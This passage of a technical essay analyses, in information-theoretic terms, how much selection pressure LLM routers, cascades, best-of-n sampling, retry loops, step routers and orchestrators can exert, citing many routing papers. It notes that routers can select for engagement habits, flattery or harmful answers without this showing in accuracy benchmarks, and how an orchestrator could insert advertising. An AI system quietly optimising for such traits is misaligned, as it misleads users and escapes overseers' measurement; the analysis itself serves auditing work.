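Routers can also learn to pick the cheapest model for almost every query. Garg and Sagtani labelled each training query with the cheapest of their four models that earned full marks from the AI judge. The smallest model got 79.3% of the labels, and all three routers they trained picked it almost every time. When they replaced the information about the query with random numbers, a router matched the labels just as often. On medical exam questions, scored against the answer key, the smallest model was right 43% of the time and the largest 83%, so a router that always picks the smallest is about 40 percentage points less accurate than one that always picks the largest.

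Garg and Sagtani partly reversed the collapse by giving the rarer labels more weight in training. The router then chose the largest model for 55% of the queries labelled for that model, up from none. But it matched only 41.6% of the labels overall, because it now often sent easy queries to large models.

*Breaking the Tie* (2026) gives another explanation, that results on single queries are too noisy to learn from. It replaces them with each model's average success over a cluster of similar queries, and reports higher accuracy than competing routers on maths, coding and reasoning. Averaging also removes what distinguishes a query from its neighbours, so it may help a router use more of its pool without helping it find the one model that can answer an unusual question.

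A router that has collapsed completely has only a constant preference, and its query-dependent information is zero.

### What traffic shares reveal

Each model's share of the traffic is enough to calculate an upper bound on query-dependent information, without seeing any queries. The bound is the entropy of those shares, since knowing the query can't remove more uncertainty about which model is chosen than there was to begin with.

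For a router that sends 90% of queries to one model and 10% to another, the ceiling is:

0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

An even split between two models would allow 1 bit, and a 99/1 split allows only 0.08. A larger pool doesn't help much if one model dominates. If one of 20 models gets 90% of the traffic and the others share the rest equally, the ceiling is 0.89 bits, compared with a per-query limit of 4.32.

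The true figure may be far below the limit if the router picks partly at random. For example, a router might always send one half of the queries to the first model and split the other half at random, with 80% going to the first model and 20% to the second. The overall split is again 90/10, but the router's choice carries only 0.11 bits of information about the query.

Sending a router the same queries repeatedly would show how much of its routing is random. If every repeat of a query goes to the same model, the router reaches its limit.

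A low ceiling also does not rule out a large effect on rare queries. If a router sends one query in a thousand to a second model, its query-dependent information is at most about 0.01 bits. But those could be all the queries about one illness, in which case everyone who asks about it would get a model that hardly anyone else sees.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of selection

A router's accuracy is a poor measure of how far its choices are from random. The best router with small models raised accuracy from 48.79% to 71.94%, which requires an average KL divergence from random routing of at least 0.16 bits. This bound follows from the data processing inequality, since getting the chosen model's answer and scoring it cannot increase the divergence. But a router that always picks its model with certainty could have the same accuracy with a divergence of 4.32 bits.

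A four-point gain in accuracy is worth 0.08 bits when it goes from 68% to 72%, but 2.3 bits when it goes from 1% to 5%. Avengers was right on only 24.6% of the queries that at most three of the 20 models could answer. Random routing would be right on at most 15% of those queries, so Avengers gained at least 0.7 bits there, more than its 0.56 bits overall. Part of that gain probably comes from favouring models that are strong on everything. Li and colleagues reasonably treat the 24.6% as a failure, since the oracle would do far better.

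Routers with nearly the same accuracy can make different choices. In *The Routing Plateau*, some pairs of leading routers chose different models on up to 70% of queries, although the typical difference in accuracy between two routers was about half a point or less. Most disagreements didn't affect the score, because both models were right or both were wrong. In the rest, each router picked the correct model about equally often.

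A router can therefore select for something else without losing accuracy. If six of eight models would answer a question correctly, a router that knew this could choose among the six by any other criterion, applying up to 2.6 bits of selection. A benchmark that measures only correctness would not detect this selection. In a related criticism, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin say in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* that existing benchmarks focus on general ability and neglect privacy, safety and hidden weaknesses that preference data can introduce.

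Some objectives, such as lower cost, are much easier for a router than correctness. An operator knows each model's prices in advance, so the router has much less to predict. In the flagship pool, the best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at 31.7% lower cost.

A router can also easily select for habits of style, because a model tends to keep them whatever the question. Suppose one of eight models ends 80% of its answers with a question that invites the user to keep chatting, and the others do so in 5% of theirs. With random routing, 14% of answers would end this way. A router that always picks the chatty model raises this to 80%, a gain of 2.5 bits, without reading the query. If the developers trained the router on how long users stay, it could learn this preference from each model's average alone.

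Other objectives may be as hard to select for as correctness. The routers that Bhatti and Vaddina trained to avoid harmful responses also fell back on a single model for unfamiliar kinds of request. A trait is easiest to select for when the models differ in it consistently, and hardest when the best model varies between queries in ways that can't be predicted from the query. Correctness on hard questions is close to the hardest case, so a router's poor results there are weak evidence about how strongly it could select for flattery, length or a political slant.

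## Several choices within one task: cascades, retries and step-by-step routing

Making several choices during one task can allow far more selection pressure than a single choice could exert. The limit on this pressure grows with every step if each choice affects what the models write next. If the choices only determine which finished answer the user receives, the limit depends on the number of answers and may be no higher than for a single choice.

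### One of N finished answers

Suppose eight models have each answered a question about a tax return, and a program reads all eight answers before passing one to the user. The program has much more information than a router that is given only the question, but the selection pressure it can exert is still limited to 3 bits, measured against choosing one of the eight answers at random.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use the term "selection rule" for any way of picking one of N samples, however the pick depends on the samples. They study independent samples from a single distribution, but the limit needs neither assumption. Let E be any property that an answer might have, such as recommending a particular accountant, and let pᵢ be the probability that answer i has it. The chosen answer can have the property only if at least one of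 the N answers does. The probability of that is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

When a router picks one of N answers, the probability that the chosen answer has a property E is at most the sum of each answer's probability of having E. For a random pick, the probability is that sum divided by N. No selection rule can therefore make E more than N times as likely as a random pick does, a limit of log2 N bits. The same limit applies to a router that chooses before any model has answered, so reading the answers does not raise it.

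The argument also covers the chosen answer's later effects, as long as the discarded answers have no effects of their own. AI agents can break this condition. If an agent deletes a file while preparing its answer, the file is gone even if the program discards the answer.

### Cascades

A cascade of eight models makes up to seven decisions to accept an answer or try the next model, because it must accept the eighth model's answer if it gets that far. It stops at the first answer it accepts, so the user receives one of eight possible answers. The proof applies if we suppose that the models the cascade never reached had answered too, and the limit is therefore log2 8, or 3 bits. Seven independent yes-or-no decisions would allow 128 combinations, or 7 bits.

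Moslem and Kelleher describe a more flexible system, cascade routing, which can pick any model next and so can skip models in the list or change their order. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trains such a system by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to good results more common. It does this because an ordinary router cannot revise its choice after seeing an answer, and an ordinary cascade cannot choose which model comes next. Eight models can be called in 40,320 different orders, but if each model answers once and works only from the query, there are still only eight answers to choose from, so the limit stays at 3 bits.

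If the cascade also gives each model the previous model's draft to improve, the later answers are no longer the ones those models would have written alone. The limit then applies relative to picking a draft at random from that chain, but not relative to routing the original query at random.

Going from two models to five raises a cascade's limit from 1 bit to 2.3, but longer cascades seem to make little use of the increase. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine kinds of confidence score. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available at the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the others.

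Bouchard also derives a formula that helps to explain this. It compares a two-model cascade with one that passes the same share of queries to the second model at random. Averaged over all possible shares, the gain in accuracy is:

p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies. A₁ is the probability that the first model's confidence score is higher on a query it gets right than on one it gets wrong. A₂ is the probability that this same score is higher on a query the second model gets right than on one the second model gets wrong. Suppose the models are right 60% and 80% of the time, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the second model's success, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 7.2 points. If the score is low mainly because the question is hard for both models, A₂ might be 0.7, and the gain falls to 4 points because the cascade sends the second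 model more questions that it also gets wrong.

Simulations supported this explanation. When Bouchard simulated scores that reflected only the current model's correctness, with an A₁ of 0.9, a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The improvement disappeared when equally accurate scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

### Best-of-n sampling

The answers can also come from one model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same query and keeps the one with the highest score.

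The average amount of selection follows from a short calculation. Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so an answer of rank u becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the natural logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives the KL divergence:

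ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8 this is 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1.74 bits. The very best answers become almost eight times as likely, where eight times is the 3-bit limit, and the median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

The calculation assumes that answers never tie or repeat. Many researchers treated the formula as always exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. The best of eight outputs is 1 in 255 cases out of 256, which is a divergence of 0.96 bits. More samples can never raise the divergence above 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no single answer has a probability above one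 in 10,000, the paper's bound puts the error for n = 8 at less than 0.02 bits.

A router that sees only the query applies 0 bits when its eight models are identical. Drawing one answer from each model and keeping the best applies up to 1.74 bits on average. If each model has an independent 1% chance of recommending a certain accountant, the router leaves that chance at 1%. A program that searches all eight answers for the recommendation will find it 7.7% of the time, a gain of 2.95 bits. Both systems have the same limit, but when the models are identical, only the program that reads the answers can approach it.

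An operator can also choose an intermediate amount of selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of best-of-N that picks randomly among the N answers, favouring those with higher scores. One setting controls how strongly the score counts. At zero the pick is purely random, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. Lower values are useful when the score is a poor proxy for quality.

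### Retrying until an answer passes

Best-of-n fixes the number of attempts in advance. A coding system might instead ask a model for a program, run some tests, and ask again until a program passes. Let a be the share of attempts that pass. The accepted programs have the same relative probabilities as before, but the failed ones are gone, so every program that can pass becomes 1/a times as likely. The selection is therefore:

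log2 (1/a) bits

If one attempt in 1,000 passes, this is 9.97 bits. The KL divergence is also 9.97 bits, because the ratio is the same for every accepted program. The formula does not depend on the number of models, so a single model with no router can apply 10 bits this way. If a router picks a model for each attempt by a fixed rule, its choice can add at most log2 k bits.

The number of attempts a retry loop needs to supply these bits grows exponentially with the number of bits. Ten bits take about 1,000 attempts on average, and 20 bits take about a million. A cleverer rule for picking among independent samples cannot do much better. Block and Polyanskiy show that when some outcomes are M times as likely under the target distribution as under the one being sampled, producing a sample from the target generally takes a number of samples proportional to M. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*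 (2025) describes the trade-off when the operator sets M as a limit. A high limit requires many samples, while a low one distorts the result by leaving out part of the target.

Real systems usually stop after some number of attempts, N, and return the last answer. A passing answer is then (1 − (1 − a)^N)/a times as likely as in a single attempt, where a is the pass rate per attempt. With a pass rate of one in 1,000, eight attempts give 2.99 bits of selection, just under the maximum of log2 8 = 3 bits, and a thousand attempts give 9.3 bits.

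### Choosing a model at every step

Step routing avoids this exponential growth. For example, an AI agent might fix a bug by reading files, editing them and running tests, with a router choosing the model for each step. The full record of the task is everything the models write and every result the computer returns.

At any step, given the record so far, the probability of the next piece of text is an average over the k models, weighted by the router's probabilities of choosing them. By the single-choice derivation, this is at most k times the probability under random routing. The computer's response to a given command does not depend on which model issued it, so those probabilities are equal in both cases. The probability of the whole record is the product over all the steps. After T steps, the router can make a given record at most k^T times as likely as it would be if every step went to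 a random model:

log2 (k^T) = T × log2 k bits

A router that chooses among eight models at each of 50 steps can exert up to 150 bits of selection, a factor of about 10^45, with 50 model calls. A retry loop would need around 10^45 complete attempts to reach 150 bits. A router that chooses between two models for each of 1,000 tokens has a limit of 1,000 bits.

Small advantages can build up over many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If random routing gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.5% of the time. A router that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 36% of the time. The router's advantage is 0.12 bits per step, which adds up to 6.1 bits over the whole task.

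The example treats each step's success as independent of how the earlier steps went, which is rarely true. *AgentRouter* (2026), which chooses among four price tiers of model at every step, instead assumes that steps affect each other. A weak model's poor work becomes part of the context for the next step, so the quality of the whole run is not the sum of separate scores for each step. Choosing among four tiers allows at most 2 bits of selection per step.

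The figure of 150 bits also depends on a baseline that few operators would use, picking a model at random for each of the 50 steps. If a router sends every step to the same model, its choices are 150 bits away from that baseline, even though a single choice could achieve the same result. Measured against picking one model at random and keeping it, the same router applies 3 bits. But the second baseline puts no useful limit on a router that does switch, because a record that needs one model's work followed by another's may be almost impossible for any model alone.

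### How often the choice matters

A router's choice between two models changes the next token only if the models would write different ones. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion differ in this way. It took the large model's answers to about 2,000 questions, 7.6 million tokens in all, and checked which token the small model would have written at each position. The small model's token was different at 10.8% of positions.

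Many of those differences were trivial, such as "let us" instead of "let's". To find the ones that mattered, the researchers had the large model continue both versions to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed. It judged that the meaning had changed for 4.9% of all tokens (2.8% in mathematics, 4.7% in code and 9.7% in general questions).

Both models always wrote their most likely token, so choosing between them has no effect where they agree. At these rates, 1,000 tokens would contain about 108 real choices, 49 of which would change the meaning, so the limit falls from 1,000 bits to roughly 108 for the exact text and 49 for its meaning. These are estimates, because the two models might disagree more often once the text differs from what the large model would have written alone. Pairs from different developers would probably also disagree more, since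 both of these models learned from the same larger system.

Skewed choices also reduce the figure. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to decide, based on the small model's proposed token, whether to replace it with the large model's. The system used the large model for 11% to 15% of tokens. As with whole queries, the entropy of those shares limits how much the choice can depend on the context, here to 0.50 to 0.61 bits per token instead of the 1 bit possible with an even split. For example, there are 2^1,000 ways to assign 1,000 tokens to two models, but only about 2^550 of them give exactly 130 tokens to the large model.

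Even so, the remaining choices had a large effect. On difficult mathematics, coding and science questions, the small model averaged 10% accuracy, the large one 50% and the combination 46%. The best of four routers that picked one model for each whole question reached 31%, while using more than twice as many parameters per token as the combination. Accuracy also depended on which tokens went to the large model. When the researchers trained the network to call the large model wherever the two models differed at all, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 55% to 40%, even though the network used the large model slightly more.

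The combined system is right 4.6 times as often as the small model alone, a gain of 2.2 bits. The most that accuracy could have shown is 3.3 bits, because the small model was already right one time in ten. Most of the selection that token routing allows is among the many possible texts the user could read, and test scores barely reflect it.

### Switching models partway through a task

Two models can agree on most tokens and still reach different final answers, because one different step changes the context for everything after it. The two models in Fu and colleagues' experiment differed on about a tenth of tokens but gave different final answers to 45% of competition mathematics questions.

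In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured this effect in coding agents. Gonuguntla stopped an agent 30% or 70% of the way through work on a software bug, rebuilt the exact state of its files, and had either the original model or a second one continue from there. The runs that kept the original model are a necessary control, because identical settings do not always produce the same output.

Switching models mid-task changed 61% to 94% of the later actions, depending on the timing and direction of the switch. In the clearest comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model replaced a 14-billion-parameter one early in the task, and the next action differed in 77% of cases, compared with 6% when the original model continued. Late switches changed less, probably because the new model started from work that was already done.

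A router that chooses once between two models provides at most 1 bit of selection, even if it chooses early and the choice changes every later action. The number of changed actions measures how sensitive the task is to the choice, not how many alternatives the router had.

The effect on results was harder to measure, because these small models solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks. Gonuguntla found five cases, all from three tasks, in which a run that changed models ended differently from the original, and none in 359 runs that kept the same model. Switching clearly changed outcomes more often than keeping the same model did, but the experiment cannot show how often it would do so for a capable agent.

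It does cast doubt on a common way of testing step routers. Developers often record each model's run once, then use those results to estimate what a router would have achieved. When Gonuguntla tried this on the same switches, the method predicted success in two cases that failed and missed all three real successes. Always predicting failure would have avoided the first two errors. The method is sound for single queries, since the question stays the same whichever model answers it.

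### Routing a whole conversation

In a conversation, the model's answer also affects what the user says next. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, argue that a router choosing the best model for each message separately is therefore short-sighted. One model might give the more complete answer now, while another asks a question that lets the user explain the real problem, which helps only later. By their analysis, choosing turn by turn is enough only if the user's future messages do not depend on the conversation so far.

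Costs also depend on the sequence of models chosen. Providers charge less for conversation history that a model has already processed, and switching to another model loses that discount, so choosing the cheapest model for the next message can make the whole conversation more expensive.

The DialRouter system learns from simulated conversations. A language model plays the user and, in a separate role, scores progress against a checklist of what that user wants, giving half marks for partly met items. A search procedure tries different sequences of models, follows the resulting conversations, and favours choices that lead to high final scores. The researchers then train a small router to imitate those choices. They also show the router how a similar conversation in the training data continued, to give it some idea of what may come next.

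With three models and at most eight turns, the limit is 12.7 bits. The main results for one family of three models, averaged over general conversations, shopping support and medical consultations, were:

| Way of choosing | Checklist items met |
|---|---|
| Random model each turn | 76.52% |
| Best single model | 77.64% |
| Best existing router | 78.00% |
| DialRouter | 83.31% |
| Search one turn ahead | 83.94% |
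| Search over whole conversations | 89.77% |

DialRouter scores 1.09 times as high as random choice, a gain of 0.12 bits. As with single queries, the gain on the measured objective is a tiny fraction of the limit.

The gap between the two kinds of search suggests that planning ahead helps, but both searches generate and score the candidate answers before choosing, which an ordinary router does not do. They could therefore gain even if all three models were identical. They also use the same scoring model that marks the final result, so they can select for its quirks as well as for good answers. In a fairer test, DialRouter was retrained on choices made by looking only one turn ahead, and its average fell by 3.54 points, to 79.77%. This supports long-term planning, at least with simulated users.

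DialRouter had a smaller advantage on unfamiliar subjects, beating the best single model by 1.95 points on legal and financial conversations, which Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. Real users may also respond less predictably than a language model given a written profile and a checklist.

A router trained on whole conversations can favour a model partly because of what that model leads users to say or ask next. Scoring each turn separately would not reward this influence.

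### Orchestrators that write the instructions

In all these systems, the router outputs only the name of a model. An orchestrator, by contrast, is a language model that directs other models, usually by splitting a task into parts, writing instructions and picking a model for each part, and combining the results. The number of available models no longer limits what such a system can do.

Suppose eight models each recommend a certain clinic in one of every million answers about back pain. A router that chooses one of them can raise that rate to at most eight in a million. An orchestrator could ask any of the eight to write an advertisement for the clinic and copy the result into its own answer. The recommendation could then appear every time, a gain of about 20 bits with a single model call.

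Three trained orchestrators do more than choose among k options. In *Router-R1*, Zhang, Feng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to question a pool of six others. Four calls, the maximum, allow 1,296 sequences of model names, or 10.3 bits. The orchestrator also writes each question. Four 20-token questions would allow about another 1,300 bits, using the 332 bits calculated earlier for an instruction of that length. The orchestrator then writes the final answer itself, so the user does not receive one of N answers from the pool.

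*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to break a task into subtasks and assign each one to one of nine models, along with a type of action such as searching or running code. It can do this over up to eight turns. *MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator for questions about images. Each call names one of five models and one of five skills, and includes a free-text query. Choosing among the 25 combinations gives up to 4.6 bits, and the query adds far more.

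All three learn by reinforcement learning, mainly from whether the final answer is correct:

| Orchestrator | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router-R1 | Exact match with the correct answer, a penalty for bad formatting, and optionally cost | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| Uno-Orchestra | 0.9 to 1 for a correct answer, depending on cost; at most 0.1 for a wrong one; small adjustments for each turn | 48.1% | 77.0% |
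| Maestro | 1 for a correct answer, and a penalty for bad formatting | 52.7% | 70.1% |

The rows use different benchmarks, so their scores are not comparable. For Router-R1, the earlier figure is for the same base model when the researchers simply prompted it to split up questions and assign the parts. Always consulting the largest model in Router-R1's pool scored 33.8%. Maestro's result is slightly higher than the 69.3% that GPT-5 scored on the same tests.

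None of these rewards specifies the right model for a given step. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and comparing routers, contrasts ordinary routers, which learn from labels for the best model, with Router-R1, which learns from the result of the whole sequence. Training can therefore reinforce any habit that tends to come before a correct answer, whether in how the orchestrator chooses a model, words a question or uses the reply. When Zhang, Feng and You added a reward for low cost, the orchestrator learned to run a cascade that no one had designed, asking small models first and turning to larger ones only when necessary.

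The gains in the table cannot be credited to model choice alone, because training improved all these habits together. Most of Uno-Orchestra's improvement came from imitating 61,201 successful examples, which raised it from 48.1% to 61.3%, and then from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which raised it to 74.5%. Both stages changed how it divided up tasks as well as which models it picked.

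One experiment does isolate a preference among models. During reinforcement learning, Cui and colleagues replaced the models' names with anonymous labels and reshuffled them for every task, so the orchestrator had to judge each model by its work. When they left the real names visible, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost per query rose from 16 to 82 cents. They concluded that the orchestrator had used brand names as a shortcut.

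Some training methods already include a better count for orchestrators. Router-R1 and Uno-Orchestra both penalise the KL divergence between the orchestrator being trained and a reference model. That divergence covers everything the orchestrator writes, including questions and plans as well as model names. The baseline is the reference model instead of random routing, so if the reference already sends every task to one model, a trained orchestrator that does the same counts as 0 bits on that choice.

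The choice of model may also become a small part of what orchestrators learn. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start another agent, which agent to give a task to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Only the choice of agent resembles routing. The survey's clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Kimi Agent Swarm, whose developer, Moonshot, reports up to 300 agents and 4,000 coordinated steps. If every agent in a swarm were a copy of the same model, log2 k would be zero, and all of the orchestrator's selection would come from the instructions it writes and the results it keeps.

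## Whether bits add up across millions of separate queries

Within a single task, an early choice changes the text that later models read. Queries from different people usually have no such connection. Suppose a router with a fixed rule handles a million queries, each from a different person, and no answer affects any later query. Mathematically, the bits still add up as they do over the steps of one task. With eight models, the router can make a given record of all the answers up to 8^1,000,000 times as likely as random routing would, which is 3 million bits.

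This total of 3 million bits is a poor measure of how much the router steers outcomes. If a million queries are each routed uniformly at random among eight models, every possible sequence of choices has a probability of 2^−3,000,000. A router that replayed yesterday's random choices would therefore score the full 3 million bits without favouring any outcome.

### One decision that looks like 143,000 bits

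Suppose one of eight models gives harmful answers to 8% of queries and the other seven never do. Random routing sends that model an eighth of the traffic, so 1% of answers are harmful, or about 10,000 in a million. A router that always picks that model raises the number to about 80,000.

Random routing would practically never reach 80,000. If each query has an independent 1% chance of a harmful answer, the total rarely strays more than a few hundred from 10,000. The probability of a much higher total depends on the KL divergence between a harm rate of 8% and one of 1%:

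0.08 × log2(0.08/0.01) + 0.92 × log2(0.92/0.99) ≈ 0.240 − 0.097 = 0.143 bits

Multiplying this by the number of queries gives the exponent in the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of an extreme total. *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (Zhu, Li and Hayashi, 2022) gives both this bound and reverse bounds, which limit the same probability from below. Together, these bounds show that the chance of at least 80,000 harmful answers is between 2^−142,679 and 2^−142,668.

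Yet a single decision produces this total. If an operator picked one model at random and used it for every query, there would be a one in eight chance of picking the harmful model and getting about 80,000 harmful answers. Compared with that random choice, the decision amounts to 3 bits. It also takes no skill, since the operator might have chosen the model because it was the cheapest or came first alphabetically.

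The larger figure also depends on details that make no difference to users. If the harmful model always fails on the same 80,000 queries, random routing can produce 80,000 harmful answers only by sending that model all of those queries. The probability of that is 8^−80,000, so the same router with the same number of harmful answers would score 240,000 bits. The figure grows with traffic too, so twice as many users would double it even though nobody had decided anything more.

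The 143,000 bits measure the strength of the evidence in the record against the router having chosen at random. An auditor who could recognise harmful answers would gather an average of 0.143 bits of this evidence per query. After 100 queries, the auditor would have about 14 bits, or odds of roughly 20,000 to 1 against random choice.

The bit total therefore greatly exaggerates the intelligence behind the result. But the 70,000 extra harmful answers are real, even if the decision that caused them counts as only 3 bits. Weak selection can do a lot of damage if a large service applies its result to everyone.

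### Which outcomes compound

The effect of the per-query limit depends on the outcome being measured. An average total is the sum of the probabilities for each query. A router can raise each probability by a factor of at most eight, so it can raise the total by no more than that. In the example, no router choosing among these models could average more than 80,000 harmful answers per million, however much it knew about the queries, and always picking one particular model is enough to reach that maximum.

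The chance of at least one disaster behaves in much the same way. If random routing has a 1% chance of causing a disaster somewhere in a million queries, another router can raise this to 8% at most. The factors multiply only when an outcome requires several particular queries to go wrong together:

| Outcome over a million queries | Largest factor over random routing |
|---|---|
| Average number of harmful answers | 8 |
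| At least one harmful answer | 8 |
| Harmful answers to both of two named queries | 64 |
| Harmful answers to all of twenty named queries | about 10^18 |
| One exact record of every answer | 8^1,000,000 |

A total of 80,000 belongs with the lower rows because it requires tens of thousands more queries than usual to go wrong in the same period. This is why its probability under random routing is so small, even though the average is only eight times higher.

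### Counting policies instead of queries

A second limit applies to the routing policy as a whole. Suppose a developer picks one of M policies and uses it for a year. As with a single choice among k models, a random draw from the same set would pick the developer's policy with probability 1/M, so the developer's choice can make any outcome of that year at most M times as likely as a random draw does. The choice therefore provides at most log2 M bits of selection, however many queries the policy handles.

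The limit holds even if the developer looks at the whole year's queries before choosing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the equivalent result for data analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst studies a dataset and then picks one of M next steps. Each step would have had a probability of at most β of giving a misleading result if the analyst had fixed it in advance. When the analyst picks the step after seeing the data, that probability is at most Mβ.

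In the harmful-answer example, there are eight policies that always use one model, so choosing among them makes M equal to 8 and the limit 3 bits. If a developer can instead assign any model to each of a million queries separately, M is 8^1,000,000. Drawing a policy at random from that set is the same as random routing, so the limit is again 3 million bits. Summing the bits over queries is therefore correct for a policy that can treat every query as a separate case.

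Most policies are much simpler than that. A table that assigns one of 14 models to each of seven task types, like the one Lee fitted, has 14^7, or about 105 million, possible versions. Choosing one of them provides at most 7 × log2 14, or about 27 bits, of selection. Splitting each task type by three languages gives 21 entries and about 80 bits. Not all of those 80 bits could select for accuracy in the table Lee finally adopted, because only five of its 21 entries went to a model that scored higher than all the others, and price decided the other 16.

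The limit rises quickly as a router distinguishes more kinds of query. With eight models, a router that uses one yes-or-no fact about each query distinguishes two kinds, which gives 64 possible rules, or 6 bits. Each further fact doubles both the number of kinds and the number of bits, so ten facts allow 3,072 bits and twenty allow about 3.1 million. But a router would reach the twenty-fact limit only if it chose a model separately for each of about a million kinds of query. Real routers seem to be far from this. *The Routing Plateau* found that they mostly favour the same few strong models, so many of their separate choices repeat the same decision.

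The policy limit also depends on the starting set of policies. If a company considers only two policies, and both send every medical question to a dangerous model, choosing between them contributes at most 1 bit. The count leaves out the danger because the selection that led to it happened when someone drew up the set.

Bits add up while developers are still choosing a router, but serving a million queries with the finished router adds none. If a team improves its router in ten rounds, trying 32 variants in each and keeping the best, it has followed one of 32^10 possible paths, so it has applied at most 50 bits of selection. Dwork and colleagues show that the limits add in this way even when each round builds on the results of earlier ones. They also describe a method that slows the accumulation by telling the team only whether each check against the test data passed or failed. If a team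 makes 100 such checks and at most three fail, there are 166,751 possible sequences of results, so the checks can pass at most about 17 bits of information from the test data into the team's later choices.

### What n labels can select

Developers usually train a router on labels, such as whether a given model answered a given query correctly, rather than writing out a list of policies. If the prompts, the training program and its random seed stay fixed, the resulting policy depends only on the labels. There are 2^n possible sets of n binary labels, so training can produce at most 2^n policies. A hundred binary labels therefore provide at most 100 bits of selection, however many queries the router later handles.

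The baseline for this limit is a router trained the same way on coin-toss labels. If the developers also try sixteen random seeds and keep the best result, that choice adds at most 4 bits.

A router trained on coin tosses may still be far from random, so the prompts need separate attention. Mao and colleagues found something similar when they trained language models with random rewards, which they prove carry no information about which answers are correct. In one experiment, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random text. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. The prompts affected the outcome without any meaningful labels, so counting labels would not capture their effect.

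For large datasets, the label limit is too loose to be useful. If developers label eight models' answers to each of 300,000 queries as right or wrong, they have 2.4 million labels and a limit of 2.4 million bits, which is hardly better than adding up the bits across queries. Training cannot use most of those bits, partly because many different sets of labels lead to the same router. For example, changing one label will rarely change which model handles a query about tax.

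Many labels are also predictable. If a model is right 95% of the time, each label recording whether it was right carries 0.29 bits on average instead of 1.

The size of the trained components also sets a limit, which may be far lower than the number of labels. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a 7-billion-parameter language model's accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, supplied up to 90,000 binary rewards. But the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so training could only choose one of 2^208 possible models. Picking the best of seven learning rates added less than 3 bits.

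The same reasoning applies to routers. Suppose a router turns each query into 768 numbers, multiplies each by a trained weight, and uses the stronger of two models if the sum is positive. Such a rule can't divide a large set of queries in every possible way. A standard result in learning theory, Sauer's lemma, limits the number of ways it can divide n queries to:

(e × n/d)^d

Here e is about 2.718 and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of queries that the rule can divide in every possible way. With d equal to 768, the formula gives about 9,050 bits for a million queries, compared with a million bits if every choice were independent. A second million queries would add only 768 bits.

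### How far a test score can mislead

A developer who tries many policies on the same test questions and keeps the best will usually overestimate how good it is, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, limit this error using the mutual information between the choice and the test scores, which they call information usage. On average, the selected policy's test score differs from its true value by at most:

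σ × √(2I)

I is the information usage in nats, and σ describes how much each policy's score varies from test to test. The proof assumes that large deviations are no more common than they would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Test accuracy meets this condition because it is always between 0 and 1. For accuracy on n independent questions, σ is at most 1/(2√n), and the limit becomes √(I/(2n)).

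The 27 bits of a seven-entry table are about 18.5 nats. If a developer chooses and scores the table on the same 294 questions, as Lee did, the measured accuracy could be too high by up to 17.7 percentage points on average. This limit assumes the questions are independent, although some of Lee's are translations of others. With 30,000 independent questions, the limit falls to 1.8 points.

The formula also shows why counting labels fails for large datasets. For a router that learns to predict n binary labels, the label count limits I to n × 0.69 nats. The n cancels out of the formula, leaving a limit of 59 points no matter how much data the developer collects. Russo and Zou get a useful result by replacing the label count with a limit that is based on the VC dimension and grows much more slowly than n.

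Information usage can be far below any of these counts when one policy is much better than the rest. If that policy would win on almost any set of test questions, the choice hardly depends on luck, and I is close to zero. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, one truly better than the rest, Russo and Zou found that information usage and error both shrank as that candidate's advantage grew.

For the same reason, their bound does not limit how much a choice affects users. Suppose the operator in the harmful-answer example would have picked the cheapest model regardless of the test results. Information usage is then exactly zero and the test score is unbiased, but the router still produces 70,000 extra harmful answers.

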